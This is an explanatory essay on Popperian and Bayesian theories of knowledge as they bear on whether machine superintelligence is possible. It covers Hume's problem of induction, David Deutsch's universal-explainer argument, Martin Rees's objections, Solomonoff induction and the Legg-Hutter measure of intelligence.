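# Popperian critiques of the case for superintelligent AI: can knowledge creation be bounded or scaled?

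## Two theories of knowledge and the idea of superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Most people who take the idea seriously expect that such an intellect, if it ever exists, will be a machine. The dispute is over whether a machine could gain knowledge at a rate, or of a kind, that humans could never match. People who agree about what computers can do still give opposite answers, so engineering alone does not settle the question. Much of their disagreement comes from two theories of what knowledge is and how it grows.

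Critical rationalism is the philosopher Karl Popper's (1902–1994) theory of knowledge. He held that knowledge grows when people guess solutions to problems and then eliminate errors through criticism and testing. Proof and confirmation play no part in this process. Bayesianism, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, holds that rational belief comes in degrees, which obey the rules of probability and change with the evidence according to a fixed formula. Both theories have to address the problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in 1739.

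### The problem of induction

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to general or future ones. In Hume's example, people expect a loaf of bread to nourish them because every similar-looking loaf they have eaten has done so. Hume accepted that people draw such conclusions, but he asked what argument could justify them.

The inference seems to need a further premise, roughly that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Leah Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's case against it as a dilemma. Hume recognised two kinds of argument that might establish the principle. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction. But we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course tomorrow and the next loaf will poison whoever eats it, so a demonstrative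 argument cannot establish the principle. The other kind is an argument from experience, which holds that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones because they have done so until now. But this argument also moves from the observed to the unobserved, so it relies on the principle it is meant to establish and is circular.

Hume concluded that custom, or habit, drives these inferences rather than reason. After seeing flame and heat together many times, people expect heat from the next flame by a kind of natural instinct. This explains why they have expectations but gives them no argument for trusting one over another. Bertrand Russell thought that if the problem had no solution, there would be "no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity".

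Philosophers have since challenged nearly every step of Hume's argument. One reply is that even if no argument can show that the next loaf will nourish, an argument might still show that it very probably will. Much Bayesian work takes this approach. Popper, however, agreed with Hume.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper accepted that no number of observations can establish a general law. He went further than Hume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, in holding that scientists never actually use induction. Observations can instead refute laws. A single working perpetual motion machine would refute the law that there are none, although no number of failed inventions can verify it. Inferring from a counter-instance that a law is false is deductive, so it needs no Uniformity Principle. Popper could therefore claim to have solved Hume's problem without induction,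 which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, "plays no role in his account of theory choice".

Popper knew that refutation is less clear-cut in practice than in logic. An instrument may be faulty, and scientists often keep a theory despite awkward results until they have a better one. Observation reports can also be challenged, because people interpret what they see using theories they already hold.

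In *The Reach of Explanations* (2011), David Deutsch, a physicist and the best-known living defender of Popper's theory of knowledge, gives an everyday example of the same point. Before the year 2000, he had seen thousands of calendars whose year began with "19" and none that began with "20". He still expected "20" at midnight on 31 December 1999 because he understood how calendars work. If he had extrapolated from repetition alone, he would have expected "19" again. Deutsch argues that we need a theory to tell which features of past experience will recur.

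Theories, on this account, start as guesses. In a lecture that became a chapter of his book, Popper (1966), in *Objective Knowledge*, wrote the process as a schema:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem, TT a tentative theory that might solve it, and EE the attempt to eliminate error, mainly through critical discussion. P₂ is the new problem the criticism produces. Popper recommended proposing several rival theories at once where possible and criticising each of them. He measured progress by the distance between the old problem and the new one, and held that the best theories lead to deeper, unexpected problems. He also applied the schema to living things, with a species' way of surviving as the tentative theory and the struggle for survival as the elimination of error.

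The problem of why winter returns every year is a good worked example. An obvious conjecture, that winter comes when the Earth is farther from the Sun, soon fails under criticism. According to CUNY Pressbooks, the distance varies by only about 3%, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in January, in the middle of the northern winter. The conjecture also implies that both hemispheres have winter at the same time, which they do not.

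A better conjecture is that the Earth spins on an axis that leans by 23.5 degrees and keeps pointing in the same direction as the planet travels round the Sun. For half the year the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun and catches its rays more directly, so each patch of ground receives more heat. For the other half the southern hemisphere does. This theory implies opposite seasons in the two hemispheres. Had travellers to the south found the same seasons there, they would have refuted it, and what they found agreed with it. The new problem is what tilted the axis in the first place. A clip from National Geographic gives one answer, a violent collision between the Earth and a body called Theia, and that is a conjecture for critics to work on in turn. (The real history was less tidy. Astronomers first proposed the tilt to explain the Sun's changing height in the sky, and the explanation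 of the seasons followed once they added a little knowledge of heat.)

Deutsch uses the same example to argue that a good explanation is "hard to vary", a point he thinks Popper left underdeveloped. He uses "explanation" to mean a statement of what is there, how it works and why, as opposed to a bare prediction. In the Greek myth, Hades abducts Persephone, the goddess of spring, and a magic seed compels her to return to him once a year. While she is away, her mother, Demeter, grieves and makes the world cold. The myth is testable, because Demeter's grief should bring winter everywhere at once, and summer in Australia refutes it. But a believer could easily repair it by adding that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself and into the southern hemisphere. Nothing about winter requires a marriage, a seed or these particular gods. The axis theory is hard to vary because no small change would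 make a tilted axis give both hemispheres the same seasons.

Many philosophers think Popper gave up too much by rejecting induction. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton (2024) calls Popper's attempt bold and rigorous but "bound to fail", because science cannot do without induction. An engineer who builds a bridge using a well-tested theory seems to rely on past tests as a guide to the future. If they are no guide, it is hard to say why she should prefer that theory to one invented this morning. Popperians reply that the well-tested theory has survived criticism and the new one has not, which is a reason to prefer it but not a reason to call it probable. Whether this reply is enough is one of the main disagreements between the two sides.

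### Bayes' theorem and a coin

A Bayesian would describe the engineer's position with a credence, a degree of belief in a statement on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayes' theorem gives the credence in a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged across the rival hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

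Suppose that a coin is either two-headed or fair, and that the prior for "two-headed" is 0.1, perhaps because it came out of a bag in which one coin in ten has two heads. Someone flips it once and it shows heads. A two-headed coin was certain to do that, while a fair coin had a probability of 0.5. The overall probability of heads was therefore

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

and the new credence in "two-headed" is

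0.1 × 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.18.

One flip has raised the credence from 0.1 to about 0.18. Ten heads in a row would raise it to about 0.99, but no run of heads would take it to 1. A single tail would reduce it to 0. Bayesians can therefore treat Popper's refutation as the extreme case of their own rule. They also hold that evidence can count in favour of a hypothesis, which Popper denied.

The result depends on the prior, and no evidence can change a prior of 0. Gizmodo reports that the British statistician I. J. Good, a committed Bayesian, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. In the coin example, the bag supplies the prior, but there is no such bag for a theory of gravity, and Bayesians disagree about what should take its place. One proposal, Solomonoff induction, weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its shortest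 program.

Popperians accept the arithmetic but object that it describes the wrong activity. Both hypotheses about the coin existed before the flip, and the calculation only moved credence from one to the other, whereas Popper's cycle depends on someone thinking of a new hypothesis. The two sides also use "knowledge" differently. A credence belongs to a believer, but Popper was chiefly interested in theories, such as those recorded in a library, that people can inspect, criticise and improve regardless of who believes them.

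### Superintelligence and universal computers

Good also wrote the best-known early argument for superintelligent machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever", and he reasoned that it could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". In the same paper, he described estimating probabilities by Bayes' theorem as the rational procedure in perception, so the Bayesian account of reasoning and the forecast of machines that outdo human reasoners have been linked since early on.

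The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as quoted by Wikipedia, gives the usual modern definition of a superintelligence as any intellect whose cognitive performance far exceeds that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom distinguishes three forms, which the computer scientist Yorick Wilks discusses critically in a lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, much as humans think better than other animals. Deutsch's objection applies to the quality form, because he holds that people can already understand anything that any mind could.

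The definitions reflect two readings of history. In an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If that is right, better brains would speed up development. Deutsch points out that people with brains anatomically indistinguishable from those of modern astronomers gazed at the stars for thousands of generations and found out almost nothing about them. On his account, that changed a few centuries ago because a whole community began to criticise received ideas and look for good explanations. His history shows that a capable brain is not sufficient for progress, but it leaves open how much a more capable one would add now that the tradition of criticism exists.

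Computational universality is the ability of a machine to run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing described such a machine on paper in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. The term describes which programs a machine could run, though it sounds like a claim about minds. A laptop that adds up a household budget could also run a program that discovers why there are seasons, but somebody would have to write that program first. It therefore takes a further argument to get from a machine's universality to an ability to create explanations.

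### The parties

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, is the central figure on the Popperian side. His main amendment to Popper concerns the purpose of science, which he takes to be explanation. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch* (Naval, 2023), he argued that Popper had not concentrated enough on explanation. One of his interviewers was Brett Hall, an Australian science educator whose own podcast explains Deutsch's books. Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, and Ben Chugg, a statistician, host another podcast, *Increments*, and have used Popper's arguments to criticize forecasts of AI catastrophe.

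Bostrom's book brought the idea of superintelligence to a wide audience. Wilks traces some of its ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and whose essays taught many readers to treat Bayes' theorem as the standard for good reasoning. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur, argues on his podcast *Doom Debates* that superintelligence is dangerous. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, has written on the risks of advanced AI and has criticised what he sees as crude uses of Popper to dismiss them.

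Most working scientists borrow from both camps without belonging to either. The cosmologist Hermann Bondi said that there is no more to scientific method "than Popper has said". Yet the physicists who detect gravitational waves use Bayesian statistics to estimate the masses of colliding black holes, then search the same signals for any departure that would refute Einstein's theory of gravity. The physicist Howard Barnum drew on both approaches in his review of Deutsch's book, *The Beginning of Infinity* (2012). He admired much of its account of good explanations, but wrote that if Deutsch and Popper meant to deny that evidence can raise the probability of a scientific law, their position was "deeply problematic". He recommended two Bayesian books as a remedy.

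## Deutsch's argument that no mind can out-explain a human

Deutsch thinks that people could one day build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human thought that could do science, make art, fall in love and be good or evil. But he denies that an AGI, or any other mind, could understand something that humans are incapable of understanding. In January 2022 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why, and he gave a two-part argument, one part about hardware and the other about software. He had already set out most of it in chapters 3, 6 and 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

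1. The human brain is a universal computer. Turing worked out what universality is, and Deutsch applies the idea to brains.
2. Universal computers differ from one another only in speed and memory, and people can add to both. This step is Deutsch's.
3. Minds create knowledge by guessing and criticising. This is Popper's theory.
4. Guessing and criticising can solve any soluble problem, so no other mind could have a more powerful method. Popper applied the method very widely, but the claim that nothing could surpass it is Deutsch's.
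5. Humans already have the program for it. Deutsch therefore calls them universal explainers, beings that can create and understand any explanation that anyone could understand at all.
6. Everything in nature has an explanation, and to suppose that some of it lies beyond human explanation is to appeal to the supernatural. This is Deutsch's step too.
7. Therefore no mind can understand anything that humans cannot, although it may get there sooner.

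Some of Deutsch's followers go further and hold that anything that can create knowledge can create every kind of knowledge. They conclude that no machine could improve itself beyond human potential.

Popper supplied the account of how knowledge grows, but Deutsch supplied nearly everything about minds and machines. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on how Deutsch's ideas clash with the Bayesian outlook, reports that he describes his work as footnotes to Popper, which is modest on this subject. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch could not recall Popper saying anything specifically about AI, which "wasn't a thing in those days".

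### Brains as universal computers

Deutsch regards Turing's theory of computation as physics, though mathematicians usually treat it as a branch of mathematics. In another conversation with Naval and Brett Hall, he said that according to the best physics we have, a computer can mimic any physical object, and a brain is a physical object. The philosopher John Searle objected that people have always compared the brain to the most complex machine of their day, such as a steam engine or a telephone exchange, and that the computer is only the latest metaphor. Nat Eliason's notes, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, reproduce Deutsch's answer that a computer, unlike a steam engine, is a universal simulator.

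Hall pointed out that a computer can also simulate a tree, and that this does not make the tree a universal computer. Deutsch replied that a tree is not a general-purpose computer. There is reason to think that a brain is one, because anyone who can follow instructions with pencil and paper can carry out, very slowly, any computation that a laptop can. Deutsch said that visitors from Alpha Centauri might have computers that were faster or had more memory, "but that's it", unless quantum theory is wrong.

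Deutsch told Patel that a person cannot run literally every program, because nobody lives long enough and some computations, such as finding the shortest route through a great many cities, could take longer than the age of the universe. He claimed that only speed and memory limit which programs a person can run. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that this would be easy. Practical difficulty does not refute Deutsch's claim, which is about what is possible in principle, but it would matter a great deal in any actual contest between people and machines.

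Deutsch argues that if a brain needs special equipment for some kinds of thought, that equipment can only be a computer, so another computer can replace it. He considers a person born without the part of the brain that makes people able to love. That part connects to the rest of the brain through neurons, which pass electrical signals, and through chemicals whose concentrations vary. An artificial device that computed the right signals and concentrations could do the same job, and the person could then love. He gives the same answer for a missing part that produces mathematical insight.

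Deutsch even thinks that an ape's brain could run a fully human intellect. Installing it would require intricate changes to the ape's neurons, and he called doing this highly immoral because it would create a person on deficient hardware. If he is right that it is possible, apes and humans differ mainly in the programs their brains run.

### The program for creating explanations

Nobody knows how to write that program, but Deutsch thinks Popper described what it does. He has come to agree with a colleague, Matjaž Leonardis, that Popper's central idea is that of a problem. In Deutsch's account, a problem is a clash between ideas that cannot all be true. When astronomers found that Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory of gravity, some proposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it. This implied where the planet had to be, so astronomers could look for it and slowly rule it out.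 Others questioned the observations. In the end, Einstein's theory was the only good explanation left.

The main reason to think this method applies to any problem is that nothing in it is specific to planets. Ideas can also clash in mathematics or morality, and people can guess and criticise there too.

Biological evolution also creates knowledge by variation and selection, but Deutsch argues that it has a limited range. He told Naval that the bombardier beetle, which squirts boiling water at its enemies, could have evolved by small steps, because even squirting cold water is somewhat useful and warmer water is a little better. No species except humans has made a campfire, although many would have benefited from one, because half of a campfire is no use. Each step in evolution has to produce an organism that can survive, whereas a person can think through a series of useless designs and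 build only the last.

The comparison shows that human thought can reach things evolution cannot, but it does not show that nothing could reach further than human thought. To support that second claim, Deutsch relies on an argument against the supernatural, which depends on his idea of a good explanation.

### Hard to vary, and reach

For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons in this sense, but the myth of Persephone is not. Deutsch compares the Greek myth with a Norse one in which winter comes whenever Freyr, the god of spring, is losing his war against cold and darkness. The Norse myth accounts for winter about as well as the Greek one. He also makes up a version in which Persephone escapes from the underworld and raids it every spring in revenge, driving its hot air up into the human world. The three stories contradict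 one another, but there is no reason to choose between them, because the only part of each that explains anything is the claim that the gods did it.

In the axis theory, by contrast, every detail helps explain the seasons, and people can check many of the details without observing the seasons. For example, they can test whether a surface facing a heat source warms up more than one that slants away from it. The Moon could not replace the Sun in the theory, because the Moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year.

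Popper made testability the mark of a scientific theory. Deutsch thinks this is not enough, because a prophet who says the Sun will go out next Tuesday has a testable theory. When the prediction fails, the prophet will choose another date and be no nearer the truth. Scientists reject most false theories without any experiment because they are bad explanations, and tests become useful only when a theory is hard to vary.

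He also stresses what he calls reach, the ability of some explanations to solve problems beyond those they were created to solve. He imagines an ancient Greek astronomer, such as Aristarchus of Samos, who has thought of the axis theory but knows nothing of the world south of Ethiopia or north of the Shetland Islands. The astronomer could still infer from the theory that days and nights last six months a little way north of the Shetlands. He could also infer that there is a region without seasons far enough south, and another beyond it where the seasons are reversed.

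Suppose the astronomer dislikes this and decides that the axis theory gives the right dates for the seasons in the known world, and that the rest of the Earth has its seasons on the same dates. The new version fits everything he has seen. But it implies that a tilted axis does not cause seasons in the south, so he can no longer say that it causes them at home. He cannot choose where the theory applies without reducing it to a rule of thumb that explains nothing.

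Reach is Deutsch's answer to a common argument from evolution. The science journalist John Horgan argues in *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, published by Scientific American, that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Eliason's notes include a version that Deutsch attributes to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who thinks that we have been lucky to understand as much as we do and should not expect the luck to last. A Popperian cannot reply that human understanding will keep working because it has worked so far, since that would be induction. Deutsch has to deny that luck is involved. He has to say that a brain that evolved on the savannah can hold an explanation of distant stars because of what the explanation contains, regardless of what the brain first evolved to do. This explains how the brain can understand far more than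 our ancestors needed to, but it does not establish that the brain can hold every explanation.

### The jump to universality

Deutsch argues from the history of other systems that the human range is complete. He defines the "jump to universality" as the tendency of gradually improving systems to undergo a sudden large increase in functionality and become universal in some domain.

Early writing systems used pictures for words. A scribe who needed to write a new word had to invent a new picture, and however many pictures scribes added, there were always words they could not write. An alphabet has a few dozen signs at most, but it covers every possible word in its language, including words nobody has coined yet. Some historians believe that people invented the alphabet only once, and that all later alphabets descend from the first or were inspired by it.

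Numerals have a similar history. In the basic Roman system the largest symbol is M, for 1,000, so writing 50,000 takes fifty Ms or a new symbol. Adding a symbol only moves the problem to larger numbers. The ten digits in use today have no such limit, because the value of each digit depends on its position.

Computer design made the jump to universality in the nineteenth century. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to print mathematical tables, and an operator had to set its cogs by hand for each table. Babbage then realized that punched cards could set the cogs. If the machine could also punch new cards for its own later use and control which card to read next, it could carry out any computation. He called this design the Analytical Engine. Babbage had not set out to build a universal computer, but he and the mathematician Ada Lovelace understood that the machine could do algebra,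 play chess and compose music as well as arithmetic.

Deutsch thinks that human creativity arrived in the same way, with one jump from a mind that could create no explanations to a mind that could create any. On this view, being a person is all-or-nothing, and there is no higher level. He told Naval, about a machine that might think of possibilities nobody had foreseen, "Once it can do the basic thing, it can do everything." The ten digits can already represent every whole number, so a better notation might make sums quicker but could not let people write any new whole numbers. Similarly, Deutsch thinks a better mind might explain things sooner but could not explain anything beyond the reach of a human mind.

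In chapter 7 of his book, Deutsch is more tentative. He guesses that every true AI would be a person. He allows that there might be levels between ordinary programs and universal explainers, but assumes there are none because he knows of no plausible argument for them. The historical examples cannot settle the matter. People can say exactly what an alphabet or a numeral system has to cover and check that it does, but nobody can yet say what the set of all explanations is or show that a human mind covers it.

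Animals look like a counterexample to Deutsch's argument. Patel described a cat that climbs on to a countertop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without having seen another cat do it. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it, which would be a limited form of creativity. Deutsch replied that genes can contain programs that handle situations no ancestor has met. A wolf running through a forest avoids trees in a pattern it has never seen, and another wolf in the same position would do the same. A dog caught in a bush shakes itself, and if that fails it stays caught, because it has no notion of briefly making things worse to get out. No animal can tell a story, which for Deutsch is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. His account fits the cat, but an advocate could attribute almost anything an animal does to a sufficiently clever inherited program, which is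 a weakness by Deutsch's own standard.

### Rees and the chimpanzee

The astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks human understanding probably has limits. In the New Statesman (2010), he suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, "just as surely as Einstein's ideas would baffle a chimpanzee". He expected us to reach the limit first when trying to understand very complex systems, above all our own brains, and thought the mathematics of space and time might also be too hard for us.

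In chapter 3 of his book, Deutsch replies to a similar remark by Rees about chimpanzees and quantum theory. He asks what capacity we are supposed to lack. If it is speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." If it is something that no added equipment could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch regards as equivalent to believing in the supernatural. The idea is as easy to vary as the story of Persephone, because someone who believed in a realm that only superhumans could understand could attribute any puzzling event to it, and could have done the same if the opposite had happened.

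*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* gives a related argument. Anything we could not understand would affect things we think we can, so even one thing beyond our understanding would undermine our knowledge of everything else. If relativity were permanently beyond us, for example, we could not properly understand how planets orbit or apples fall.

Deutsch accepts that some things are impossible, provided that someone can explain why. Patel asked him about arguments that science can never explain consciousness, or why there is something rather than nothing. Deutsch said that he could not prove them wrong but that each was a bad explanation, because one could say the same of anything. One could equally claim that a robot reciting a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. By contrast, mathematicians have proved that no method of proof can settle certain propositions, called undecidable,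 and they can explain why. Even undecidability would not prevent us from understanding the laws of physics. If a law contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists would lose some predictions, but they could still write the function as f(x), study its properties and keep the explanation.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a particular mystery can never be understood. Rees makes the more modest suggestion that some truths may be beyond humans: "Some insights might have to await a post-human intelligence." Such truths could be explained, though not to humans, so they need not be supernatural. To rule them out, Deutsch has to rely on his claim that humans are universal explainers, which his critics dispute.

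Rees answered Deutsch in the essay *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, which the website Confluence republished. He called Deutsch's book "provocative and excellent" and agreed that any process is computable in principle. But he wrote that being able to compute something is not the same as having "an insightful comprehension ...". His example was the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that a few lines of computer code can draw. Nobody who saw only the code could picture the shape as they can picture a square.

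Rees is right to distinguish running a program from understanding it, and Deutsch needs the distinction too, since he does not think that a laptop understands the programs it runs. Rees's example of the Mandelbrot set is less convincing. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the set, including that it is all one piece, without first picturing the whole of it. Nobody can picture curved spacetime either, but physicists understand it well enough to predict how black holes collide. If understanding means having a good explanation, the limit Rees has shown on what people can visualise may not limit what they can understand.

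### Problems without end

Deutsch concludes from this that "problems are soluble", meaning that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by someone with the right knowledge. If a transformation remained out of reach whatever anyone knew, he argues, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and its explanation would be a law forbidding the transformation.

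A soluble problem may still go unsolved. Deutsch told Naval that people may overlook a solution within their reach, or destroy themselves before they find it. If they fail, he said, it will be because of bad choices and not because the planet or the solar system prevented them from succeeding. In Popper's schema every solution leads to a new problem, and Deutsch infers that people will always be near the beginning, however much they discover.

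In *Is science infinite?*, also for Scientific American, Horgan sees a contradiction here, because Deutsch wants science to solve the deepest mysteries and yet always have more of them. But the two claims are compatible, because every problem could have a solution even if there were always more problems, just as anyone can count past any number without running out of numbers.

Patel suggested that if only a finite amount of matter will ever be within our reach, there must be a limit to the computing that anyone can do with it. Deutsch replied that theories of cosmology change about once a decade and that he would guess there is no such limit. If there is one, people will still be able to choose what to fill the available space with, whether mathematics, music or something nobody has thought of yet. Such a limit would mean that knowledge could not grow for ever, but it would also apply to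 every other mind in the same region, so it would not help a superintelligence to understand things that humans could not.

### What Deutsch's followers add

Deutsch tentatively assumes that nothing lies between an ordinary program and a universal explainer, but some of his followers state this as fact. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, holds that "There is no such thing as a partially universal knowledge creator," so anything that can create some knowledge can create any knowledge. The post compares minds to the general-purpose chips in washing machines, which manufacturers use because it is easier to make a universal chip and program it than to make one that can run only some programs. In the same way, it argues, a mind that could guess and criticise about only some problems would be much harder to build than one that could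 do so about all problems.

On this view, neither a dog nor AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go better than any human, creates knowledge. The dog's knowledge came from evolution and AlphaGo's from its programmers. An AI that did create knowledge could become smarter only as people do, by learning, above all by learning better philosophy. It could not redesign itself into something with more potential than a human, because no such thing is possible. The intelligence explosion that Good predicted would therefore never produce a higher kind of mind. The post separately denies that faster hardware would bring faster discovery, and it infers that AIs would be no more of a threat than evil humans are now.

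The comparison with washing machines is the weak point in the argument. Engineers can compare the costs of universal and restricted chips because they know how to build a universal one, but nobody knows how to build a universal explainer, so nobody can say that a restricted one would be harder. One commenter on the post, defending the distinction between general and specialised programs, wrote that anything able to generate hypotheses, test them and run experiments could in theory run a nail salon too. Another described Adam and Eve, a pair of automated systems that formed hypotheses about yeast, designed experiments that could refute as many of them as possible, and ran the experiments in a robotic laboratory. They rediscovered parts of cell biology, and later versions made new discoveries about some genes, but they could not run a nail salon. A follower of Deutsch has to say that the programmers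 created all of that knowledge, or else accept that a machine can create some kinds of knowledge and not others.

In *Notes on “Superintelligence” by Nick Bostrom*, Alan Forrester, who blogs about Popper and Deutsch, uses the argument against Bostrom. He writes that if a qualitatively better intelligence is possible, then science and critical discussion are not universal methods of finding the truth. Bostrom's book uses both, so in Forrester's view Bostrom relies on methods that his thesis discredits. He adds that anything beyond the reach of those methods would interact with everything else, so we "couldn't really understand anything properly".

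However, Bostrom's methods need to work only on the questions he discusses, not on everything. Popperians themselves hold that even our best theories contain errors. Deutsch told Patel that we already know quantum theory is false, and he still uses it to explain how computers work. Forrester could reply that people can hope to find and correct such errors, whereas those implied by Bostrom's thesis would be permanent. That is a real difference, but people can still learn a good deal from an explanation they can never perfect.

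## The Bayesian case that machine intelligence can far exceed ours

Deutsch's argument is about what a mind could eventually explain. Writers in the Bayesian tradition ask how well a mind infers and decides with the evidence and time it has, and they can describe ideal performance mathematically. Humans fall far short of that ideal. On this view, intelligence far greater than ours is possible, and machines that design better machines might reach it quickly.

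### The ideal reasoner

A perfect Bayesian's credences obey the rules of probability. The best-known reason for obeying them is to avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a person has a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its denial. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays, so she spends $1.02 to get back $1.

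In 1955 John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no such set of bets exists against credences that obey the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several objections to the betting argument, including that a sensible person can refuse to bet. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, the computer scientists Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give more weight to a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. Cox assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers that combine consistently, and derived the rules of probability from that.

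Coherence alone puts almost no limit on what someone can believe. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that the Moon is hollow and 0.01 that it is not is perfectly coherent, and Bayes' theorem gives only a rule for revising those credences when evidence arrives. She also needs reasonable credences to start with. In 1964 the artificial intelligence researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a single method of setting them for every question.

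Solomonoff treated each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts the data. A program is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing that string by tossing a coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs start with much more weight than long ones, in the spirit of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple theories. But no program starts with a weight of 0, so evidence can still give any of them the highest weight.

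Suppose one hypothesis takes 10 bits to write down and a rival takes 20. The shorter one starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the longer one must give the data 1,024 times the probability to catch up. Let the data be a string of binary digits. The shorter hypothesis treats them as tosses of a fair coin and gives each digit a probability of 0.5. The longer one contains a rule that predicts every digit with certainty, so a single wrong prediction would eliminate it. If its first ten predictions are correct, the two hypotheses have equal weight, because the shorter one gave those ten digits a probability of only 1 in 1,024. After ten more correct predictions, the longer one has 1,024 times the weight of the shorter one.

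Solomonoff induction predicts by averaging the predictions of all the programs, each in proportion to its current weight. Rathmanner and Hutter give a guarantee about its total error, where the error in each prediction is 1 minus the credence it gave to the digit that actually came next. If the shortest program that generates an endless sequence is 20 bits long, the errors over the whole sequence add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14. The guarantee holds only if some computable process produces the data, and Rathmanner and Hutter agree with Hume that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past. If the pattern changes, the method makes more errors, but how many more depends on how much extra program it takes to describe the change.

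Solomonoff induction also answers, on paper, the Popperian complaint that Bayes' theorem only moves credence between hypotheses that somebody has already thought of. Solomonoff's list contains every computable hypothesis from the start, including those that nobody will think of for centuries. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of Copernicus, whose model of the planets they consider far more elegant than the ancient one with its epicycles, or circles upon circles. On their account the simpler model would always have had a higher prior, even before Copernicus was born. (Copernicus used epicycles too, so the comparison is less clear-cut than they suggest.)

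No computer can carry out the method exactly. Doing so would require identifying which of infinitely many programs reproduce the data, and some programs run forever without producing the next digit. Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general procedure can identify all the programs that do this. A computer can get closer to the right weights by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how far off its weights still are.

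Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with perfect chess. A computer that searched every line of play to the end would never make a mistake, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. IBM's Deep Blue searched a tiny fraction of those lines and still beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs that compress files are rough approximations of Solomonoff's method, because compressing data means finding a short description of it. Researchers have used compression to reconstruct the evolutionary tree of 24 mammals from their DNA alone.

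Uncomputability revives the Popperian complaint. The ideal reasoner already has every hypothesis, but a real machine has to find the good ones, and the theory provides little guidance on how to do so. Supporters can reply that people face the same problem. If human thinking also only approximates the ideal, there is no obvious reason to expect it to be the best approximation possible.

### Success across environments

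Prediction is only part of intelligence, since an agent also has to act. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, examined definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. In Legg and Hutter (2007), *Universal Intelligence*, they concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

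Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and its intelligence is Υ (upsilon). Each environment, μ, is a computable world that sends the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all such environments and uses Solomonoff's weights, so a perfect score in one 10-bit environment counts as much as perfect scores in 1,024 environments of 20 bits.

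One of their examples is a guessing game in which two coins are tossed each round. The player guesses beforehand how many will show heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. A player who does not know whether the coins are fair should watch the results and change the guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Deep Blue could not do this, and its score on the formula is very low because it can play only chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

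K is uncomputable, so any practical test has to approximate the score, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

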